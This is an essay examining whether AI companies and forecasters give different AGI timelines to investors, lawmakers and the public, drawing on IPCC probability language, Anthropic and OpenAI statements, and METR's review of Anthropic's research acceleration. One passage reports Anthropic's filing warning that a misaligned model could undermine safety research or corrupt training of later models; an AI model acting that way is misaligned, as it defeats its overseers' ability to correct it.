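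Roger Pielke reports in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the shift in the policymakers' summaries was between 4% and 13% of the largest shift possible on the study's scale. Pielke, a longstanding critic of the IPCC, thinks this refutes both Hansen and Brysse, but it doesn't, because the study compared documents with one another and not with the climate. A technical report can understate a danger even if its summary emphasises the report's worst findings. The shift was largest in 2007, when the IPCC left rapid ice-sheet changes out of its projected range of sea-level rise.

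### What readers make of "very likely"

The IPCC assigns each likelihood term a range of probabilities so that its authors don't use the terms loosely. Verma, Howgego and Padma list the ranges as follows.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
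| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree.

Most readers don't absorb these definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed sentences from an IPCC report to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. They generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so high probabilities sounded lower and low ones higher. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions. Adding the numbers to the words raised this to 40%, still a minority.

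The choice of words also affects what people think of the science. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, people took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean a chance of roughly 20%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". When people completed a sentence about what sea-level rise was "unlikely", 60% chose a figure that none of the models they had seen produced, while 11% did so for "a small possibility".

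In another experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% gave people a stronger impression of scientific agreement than "unlikely" did, but didn't change how worried they were. So a forecaster who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 would probably sound better supported, without causing more alarm, by saying "a 20% chance" instead of "unlikely".

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Anyone can compare a 1996 sea level projection with today's sea level because scientists have measured the same quantity throughout. AI researchers can track test scores, but they have not agreed on a score that would count as AGI. The IPCC has published assessments since 1990, so readers can look up what it said about 2030. AGI dates come from companies, surveys and small groups that use different definitions, and there is often no authoritative text to check a headline against.

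The objection to treating deadlines as cliff edges is weaker for AGI. Warming of 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C and better than 1.7°C, so cutting emissions is still worthwhile after a deadline has passed. Some people who warn about AGI, including Nate Soares, think it could kill everyone, which would leave no second attempt. If they are right, there is a date after which safety work comes too late, even if nobody knows when it is. But someone who expects AI to transform the economy gradually can object to AGI deadlines for the same reason that Asayama and colleagues object to climate ones.

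AI experts may not be reticent even if climate scientists are. Hansen's colleagues risked their reputations and funding by sounding alarmed. Academics in AI may once have felt similar pressure, but a chief executive looking for investors has good reason to predict an early date for AGI. A listener therefore needs to know who is speaking before deciding which way to adjust the date.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm in either field. In 2026, after researchers judged that the most extreme emissions scenarios had become less plausible, the editors of *National Review* presented this as a scientific verdict against "climate alarmism". *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision to attack climate science and climate policy*, by the progressive watchdog Media Matters, reports that the editors admitted the researchers' explanation could also be seen as justifying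 climate policy. If governments slow AI development and AGI comes later than forecasters expected, critics will probably say that the forecasters were wrong. Forecasters can prepare for this by stating in advance the conditions their forecasts depend on, as Lifland and his colleagues did with their forecast for 2027.

Rode and Fischbeck's advice to think small applies well to AGI forecasts because it doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 can say which tasks AI should be able to do by next summer, and listeners can then check whether it can do them.

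Forecasters find it hard to estimate how much AI will speed up AI research, just as the IPCC found it hard to estimate how fast ice sheets would flow. A forecaster who leaves out this speedup and extends current trends may get a date that looks reasonable, but the speedup could bring AGI much sooner. She should state the omission next to the date, because most people who see the date won't read the caveats.

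## What AI companies tell investors, lawmakers and the public

People often accuse AI companies of saying that AGI is near when raising money and far off when lawmakers are discussing regulation. If a company said both things about the same milestone in the same period, that would be a clear case of audience-dependent reporting.

In the summer of 2025, Max Tegmark came close to accusing OpenAI of changing what it says about AGI to suit its audience. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the business channel CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", and Tegmark thought this was a way for the company to avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models. But many investors watch CNBC, and they are the people to whom AI companies supposedly talk AGI up. Altman had also told the Senate that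 May that the term was "weakly defined".

Anthropic provided a better test in March 2025, when it gave the government and the public dates for the same milestone.

### "Will emerge" and "could emerge"

That month, the White House was collecting advice for a national plan on AI. Anthropic sent a long submission and summarised it on its website. Both documents concern what the company calls "powerful AI", a milestone at least as demanding as AGI under most definitions. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It could also control laboratory equipment and robots.

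In the post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The submission's verb is weaker, and its window runs to the end of 2027.

The post attributes its forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the essay says that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer. Amodei described a possibility, which the post presents as an expectation.

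So the public got a firmer date than the government did, which is a mild version of what the accusation predicts. But on the first page of the submission, Anthropic also wrote, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." That sets an unhedged deadline of January 2029, and an official who read only that page would not have thought powerful AI was remote. Anthropic also linked to the submission from the post, so it was not trying to stop people from comparing them. Careless editing seems a more likely explanation than tailoring the date to each audience.

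The accusation assumes that a company talking to the government mainly wants to be left alone, but Anthropic wanted the government to act and so had little reason to give it a distant date. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to test AI models for national security risks, and said that developers should have to run such tests themselves if there was evidence of critical risks. It also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI tools wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video. Some of these measures would constrain Anthropic and others would bring it business, but all seem more pressing if powerful AI is close.

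### What the forecast committed Anthropic to

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the forecast more precise. As far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for anything like AGI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed in September that the company's view was still much the same.

Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's descriptions that powerful AI could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do these things at the start of July 2027.

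Anthropic's wording leaves unclear what probability it had in mind. "We expect", in the post, suggests more than 50%, while "could", in the submission, might mean 25%. Greenblatt assumed about 50% for the sake of argument and put his own probability at about 6%. The ambiguity is convenient for Anthropic because it can cite the post if powerful AI arrives on time and the submission if it doesn't.

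Greenblatt read the sentence about "this Administration" as implying a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029, and noted that this was compatible with only 25% by early 2027. Someone who held both estimates could sincerely have written Amodei's essay and everything in the submission, but not the post.

Greenblatt wanted to find out who was right before 2027, but Anthropic had given few predictions for the time in between. So he compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length, with powerful AI arriving in March 2027. This gave him a rough idea of what Anthropic should expect before then.

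| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Virtually all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Not given here | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

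He thought progress would be three to four times slower than this, so he expected December 2026 to look like the first row. His main reason was a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On that trend, by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three hours.

AI has progressed faster than that trend. Benjamin Todd estimates that it reached three-hour tasks in April 2026. Greenblatt also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion in May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached that by July 2026. AI has since solved at least one mathematical problem of the kind that makes a person famous, which is part of what would be expected of a machine that rivals Nobel Prize winners.

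But progress has probably been slower than the table requires. By September 2026, AI should have been completing tasks that take many months. That month, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He was not describing Anthropic's work, however, and Anthropic may have been further ahead. Greenblatt had said that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 only to about 15% even if progress kept pace with the table until June.

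As of December 2026, the forecast is still unresolved, though Amodei's expectation seems to have moved a little later. In June, he told policymakers in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer". That suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which is later than the post's estimate but well within the deadline on the first page of the submission. Anthropic had not changed the post by late November 2026. Companies rarely edit old announcements, but readers of this one can't tell from it that the estimate seems to have changed.

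### What OpenAI told the Senate

The best evidence against the accusation is Altman's Senate testimony. In May 2025, he told a committee that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). By AGI he meant roughly a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. At the same hearing, according to Fortune (2025), he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He therefore gave lawmakers a near date while arguing for light rules, whereas the accusation predicts that he would have given a distant one.

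Altman and Anthropic both used the president's term as a deadline instead of naming a year. An administration may like to hear that a historic invention will arrive while it is in office. If Altman and Anthropic chose the wording for that reason, they tailored it to the audience without changing the date.

Altman changed his message about regulation much more than his message about dates. In 2023 he urged Congress to create an agency to license and audit AI models. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, complained that by 2025 Altman was opposing all meaningful regulation and acting as if AI had no major downsides. This complaint is a little unfair to Altman's written testimony, in which he said that AGI had to be safe and would create "new risk areas". But he spent only a few lines on this and predicted that the good would outweigh the bad by "orders of magnitude". Two years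 had passed and the government had changed, and the two testimonies can't show whether he had changed his mind or only his pitch.

The table lists OpenAI's main statements about timing since 2024.

| Date | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Readers of Altman's essay | Superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away |
| January 2025 | Readers of Altman's blog | OpenAI knows how to build AGI |
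| May 2025 | Senators | AGI by January 2029 |
| Autumn 2025 | The public | A goal of automated AI research by March 2028 |
| 3 September 2026 | Reporters | "Welcome to the AGI era" |
| 9 September 2026 | Policymakers | AI that improves itself with no human help "is not happening today" |

The early statements are roughly compatible. Counted from September 2024, "a few thousand days" could mean anything from two thousand days (spring 2030) to nine thousand (2049), and the phrase referred to superintelligence, which is more advanced than AGI. The March 2028 goal is before the deadline Altman gave the Senate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the company might be quite wrong about such dates.

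The last two rows look more suspicious. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's new model with that phrase. Six days later, Lehane addressed policymakers without using the term AGI and assured them that fully autonomous self-improvement had not begun. A critic could easily say that OpenAI tells customers one story and regulators another.

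The pair fails the test, though, because AGI and fully autonomous self-improvement are different milestones, and a company can believe it has reached one and not the other. It is reasonable to complain that Lehane dropped a word his colleague had just used proudly, but he was not trying to delay regulation. He called for mandatory national safety rules, wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and warned that the opportunity to pass good policy was closing.

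### What investors hear

Much less is public about what OpenAI tells investors. Executives pitch in private, and in June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed its S-1, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that in a statement published around the same time, Altman set out plans to build an automated AI researcher and to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Both prospective shareholders and regulators could read this statement. Fahrutdinov describes an earlier financing document in which OpenAI warned investors about the ordinary business risks of lawsuits, geopolitics and its dependence on Microsoft.

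The financial projections reported in the press are evidence against the accusation. In 2025, a critic of AI forecasts noted that OpenAI reportedly expected revenue of about $100–120 billion in 2029, and Anthropic $34.5 billion in 2027. Microsoft's annual revenue was already about $250 billion. The critic expected a company about to build AGI to project far more than $34.5 billion. If the projections reflected what the companies believed, then the companies gave investors a sober account and exaggerated to the public.

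One reply was that revenue lags behind capability, because businesses take time to adopt new tools and a company might reserve its best AI for research. Another was that OpenAI suspected investors wouldn't believe higher figures. A sceptic then asked whether OpenAI was supposed to be honest when it said AGI was coming soon and dishonest when it implied otherwise. The question was fair, but the projections turned out to be much too low, so they are poor evidence that the companies privately expected slow progress. If OpenAI did lower its figures to seem credible, that would be strategic reporting in the opposite direction to what its critics allege.

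Neither set of projections includes a date for AGI, so they can't show whether the accusation is true. Proving it would require evidence that companies gave investors an earlier date than they gave lawmakers, and there is hardly any public record of what investors heard.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Until 2026, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care about the word AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft stated that if OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

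In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Its charter's test for AGI, "most economically valuable work", was too vague for a contract worth billions. So in a 2023 agreement, the two companies defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents OpenAI gave investors. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

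An investor who read those documents and a senator who listened to Altman would have understood "AGI" very differently. A system could work at human level in many fields without being able to earn $100 billion. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully given the two audiences different dates, though there is no sign that it did.

The AGI clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. It applied only to whether AGI had arrived, so it had less bearing on forecasts. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

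About four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether its new model qualified. Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Such a remark could have had contractual consequences under the old agreement with Microsoft, but it had none under the new one. The change in contract may not explain the timing of his remarks, since OpenAI had also just released a far more capable model.

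### Near and remote at the same time

Belsunces Gonçalves argues in the "deep hype" paper that AGI's promoters present it as imminent, so that investors hurry and governments stay out of the way, but also as remote, so that nobody can hold the promoters to account. On this view, a near date is itself an argument against regulation, because a government that fears losing a race will not want to slow its own companies down. This charge is subtler than the usual accusation and better describes Altman's 2025 testimony.

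The evidence for deep hype is still weak. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper lists dates from several people. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024, Altman spoke of a few thousand days, and Amodei wrote of 2026 or much later. The paper attributes such shifts partly to funding cycles but doesn't compare the dates with any funding rounds. Most of the variation comes from different people answering somewhat different questions. The paper also mistakenly places a well-known open letter of March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing held that May, which reduces confidence in its argument about timing.

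In a discussion at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei stood by his view that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. They were speaking to the same audience, so a difference in audience doesn't explain their different forecasts. Someone who quoted Amodei from a pitch to investors and Hassabis from a briefing for lawmakers could make the industry seem to change its forecasts to suit its audience, even though neither man had contradicted himself.

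Hassabis has been fairly consistent. He said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away" (Axios, *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, 2025), and that June he said it would begin to happen in 2030. Google can fund AI research from its other businesses, so he may have less need than Amodei to excite investors.

AI executives also tend to give earlier dates than academics do, which isn't necessarily tailoring either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who worried about crying wolf, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. Many people at those companies would then sincerely expect AGI early and give the same dates to any audience.

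### The opposite accusation

Other critics think AI companies exaggerate how close and dangerous AGI is because they want regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would sideline its competitors. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Altman has also condemned "doomerism" as a way of gaining power, though he told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that blind optimism was bad too.

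In a June 2026 essay, Amodei told policymakers that powerful AI was probably a year or two away and asked them for binding regulation. Under his proposal, outside experts would have to test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block its release.

Anthropic stands to gain from some of the policies it asks for. A rich company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller one trying to catch up, and tighter export controls would hold back Chinese rivals. On the other hand, a threshold based on computing power would apply to Anthropic's own models first and exempt most small developers. Amodei also proposed safeguards against political favouritism.

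Having a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a company has done so. If Anthropic were using early dates to steer lawmakers, one might expect it to give them an earlier date than it gives everyone else. In March 2025 it did roughly the reverse, giving the White House the more cautious wording. Anthropic might still be giving everyone the same exaggerated date, but to show that, Sacks would need evidence such as internal messages in which executives admitted they expected a later one.

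The date a company gives for AGI is also a poor guide to the regulation it will ask for. Altman talked about powerful AI as a serious prospect throughout, but he wanted a licensing agency in 2023 and light regulation in 2025, and by September 2026 his company was calling for mandatory rules. By July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed that outsiders should test the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), even though Hassabis had been giving later dates than the other two. All three run leading AI companies and may benefit from the same rules, as Sacks could argue, but that shared interest wouldn't explain why their dates differ.

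Gary Marcus suspects instead that the warnings are aimed at shareholders and an angry public. He called Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". Both companies had warned about AI and taken steps towards selling shares within about two weeks, but they warn about AI so often that almost any filing would have come soon after a warning. Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the S-1 it published that October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

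### Does talk of AGI divert lawmakers?

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argues that "the real danger is not in the future" and that AI companies' talk of distant threats draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. This could be true even if every executive sincerely believed their own AGI timeline.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) offers some supporting evidence from Congress. Leach grouped short passages from six Senate hearings on AI oversight into themes. The hearings took place in 2023 and 2024 and included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to lead. Senators often repeated these ideas without the qualifications. For example, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure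 cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach argues that such promises let lawmakers overlook present harms, such as scams, discrimination and pollution from data centres. The study did not compare the timelines witnesses gave with what they told investors, so it can't support the accusation that they tailored their timelines to their audience. If anything, it suggests that companies can argue against strict rules more effectively by saying AI is unstoppable than by saying it is far off. A senator who thinks AI is unstoppable may not try to slow it even if he expects it soon. Blumenthal, for example, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and still didn't believe a pause would happen.

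The study is weaker evidence that talk about the future crowds out discussion of present problems. Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each theme came up, and nobody can say what the senators would have discussed otherwise. Two of the six hearings were about current problems, journalism and election deepfakes. The witnesses also didn't all present the same view. At the first hearing, Altman asked for his licensing agency, while Marcus, a critic of the industry, gave a more distant timeline, telling the senators that AGI was not that close.

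## One Anthropic estimate as told to the public, an evaluator and investors

In 2026, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its own research and described the result to the public, METR and prospective shareholders within about three months. Two of these descriptions come from the public and private versions of one report. They concern the same quantity at the same time, so they can be compared more fairly than most statements about AGI dates.

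### Why the speed-up affects the date

If the work remaining before AGI would take six years at the pace of 2025, it would take four years at one and a half times that pace and three at twice that pace. A forecaster who extends current trends therefore needs to know how fast research is going inside the leading companies.

The cause of a speed-up also matters, because a company that speeds up by hiring has to keep hiring to go faster still, while with AI each better model can help build the next one sooner. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new paper on whether this feedback could become self-sustaining. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that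 year.

People measure AI research acceleration by estimating either how much faster research goes than it would without AI, or how much faster models are improving than they did before. The answers can differ, because a company that doubles its staff will probably improve its models faster than before even if AI contributes nothing. Anthropic's August statement compared research with and without AI, while METR's main estimate in November compared progress with an earlier period.

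### The two versions of the August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software. The company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because the models had outgrown its best tests of their research ability.

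The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, requires extra precautions once a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" is reached. That threshold seems to be about a doubling.

METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

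The public sentence was true if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but it left out the company's doubt about that estimate. Like the vague messages in Crawford and Sobel's model, it covered a range of values, so a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up factor of 1.2 or 1.9. The reader could not have known that Anthropic thought the factor might already have passed 2.

Outsiders did have some hints. Anthropic reported in its June essay *When AI builds itself* that its engineers' daily code output had risen eightfold, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. METR argued in a note that summer that the speed-up for Anthropic's researchers was plausibly more than twofold.

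In a review published in May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to be very informative, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. The August report did address that possibility, which makes the missing doubt more noticeable.

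### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR ran a much closer investigation from 12 August, two days before the risk report came out, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

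Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The table gives METR's calculations with that index.

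| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates METR's uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the tests are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

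METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed this was a subjective judgment. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for the training run.

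METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" can both be true. Suppose the pace of improvement has doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives about 2.1. The calculation is rough because it treats progress on tests as the speed of research, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the current pace is compared with the old pace or with what the pace would be now without AI.

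Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

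The redacted details matter for forecasting AGI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. A forecaster would want to know which bottlenecks METR had considered and how close they were. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not reach a firm answer.

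### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October, three days before METR finished its work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives the document's length as 335 pages. The company told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research", including research on safety. It warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models.

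Faster research was also part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. He thought the filing downplayed the danger quite a lot. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. The judgments are compatible because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz thought it was trying too hard to sound like one.

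Anthropic strengthened its statement about acceleration over the next two weeks. On 2 November, it added a passage about its safety threshold, telling investors that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the definition. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies this passage as new. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

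According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56–63 billion before fees. It is unclear whether Anthropic would want to overstate or understate the estimate to help the sale. Some investors would pay more for a company whose research was accelerating, while others would worry about the danger or about safety rules that might delay a product. Anthropic could also face liability for misleading investors in either direction.

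### Why the versions differ

Some of the change between August and November was probably real. On 23 September, METR recorded its view that the then-unreleased Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) published this view in November. Mowshowitz also traces a rise in the published estimates. In late September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document accompanying its model Opus 5.5. The figure was about 1.7 in a later document for the model Haiku, and adding newer internal models brought METR's figure to 1.9.

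Newer models can help explain why Anthropic made a stronger claim to investors in November than to the public in August, but not why the two August versions differed, since the private estimate was already just under two.

Secrecy explains the redactions in METR's assessment better than it explains the wording of the August report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that AI was making the company's research faster but that the size of the effect was hard to pin down. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that rivals could use them to speed up. That is plausible for measurements of particular training methods, but much less so for the admission that the total speedup might exceed two, from which a rival would have learned almost nothing about how to achieve it.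 Six weeks later, Anthropic itself published a minimum of 1.5.

The threshold probably had more to do with it. If a company has to say whether it has reached two, and its best estimate is just under two, "not yet" is a natural answer. But a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic reported which side of the threshold its central estimate fell on but not how likely the answer was to be wrong, which made it sound much firmer than it was.

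That may have been careless, or Anthropic may have chosen the wording because it was reassuring. The company had a motive, because admitting that it had crossed the threshold would have brought extra obligations. But it gave the fuller version to an evaluator who had already criticised its previous report. It also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and evidently let METR publish the embarrassing comparison. A company determined to hide the doubt is unlikely to have done either. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August, such as an unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards.

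On this evidence, the August wording was mildly misleading because it was selective, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended to mislead. It also fits poorly with critics' claim that the company exaggerates AI progress to frighten lawmakers, because the public got the less alarming version.

The omission doesn't seem to have hidden an immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if people hear it while the risk is still low, so omitting the doubt mattered even though METR agreed with the overall rating.

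METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' assessment in November, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic's statement to investors five days later was narrower because it relied on future models. The distinction is convenient for the company, which can accept that it has met the threshold without conceding that its August statement was wrong. It could still be correct, as METR's figures are compatible with AI speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. Most of the evidence that might show whether Cotra or Anthropic is right is redacted, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena it.

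## What AI researchers say in public and in anonymous surveys

METR could compare Anthropic's public statement with a private one because the company had written both down. Few researchers keep a private forecast that outsiders can read, and if a researcher gives everyone the same insincere date, comparing her statements won't reveal that it is insincere. The economist Timur Kuran has a theory of when people hide their views in this way, and social scientists have ways of estimating how many people do.

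### How a whole group can hide what it thinks

*Preference falsification* means misstating one's private view in public because of social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he left the country 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile and insisted in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

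Each person in Kuran's model has a private preference *x*, which is how she would vote in a secret ballot, and a public preference *y*, which is the one she declares. Both lie on a scale from 0 (keep the government) to 1 (replace it). Her payoff is R(*y*) + N(*y*|*x*). R(*y*) is the payoff from her reputation. Others reward or punish her for the side she takes, and the rewards grow with the number of people already on that side. N(*y*|*x*) is the payoff from her integrity, and it falls as *y* gets further from *x*.

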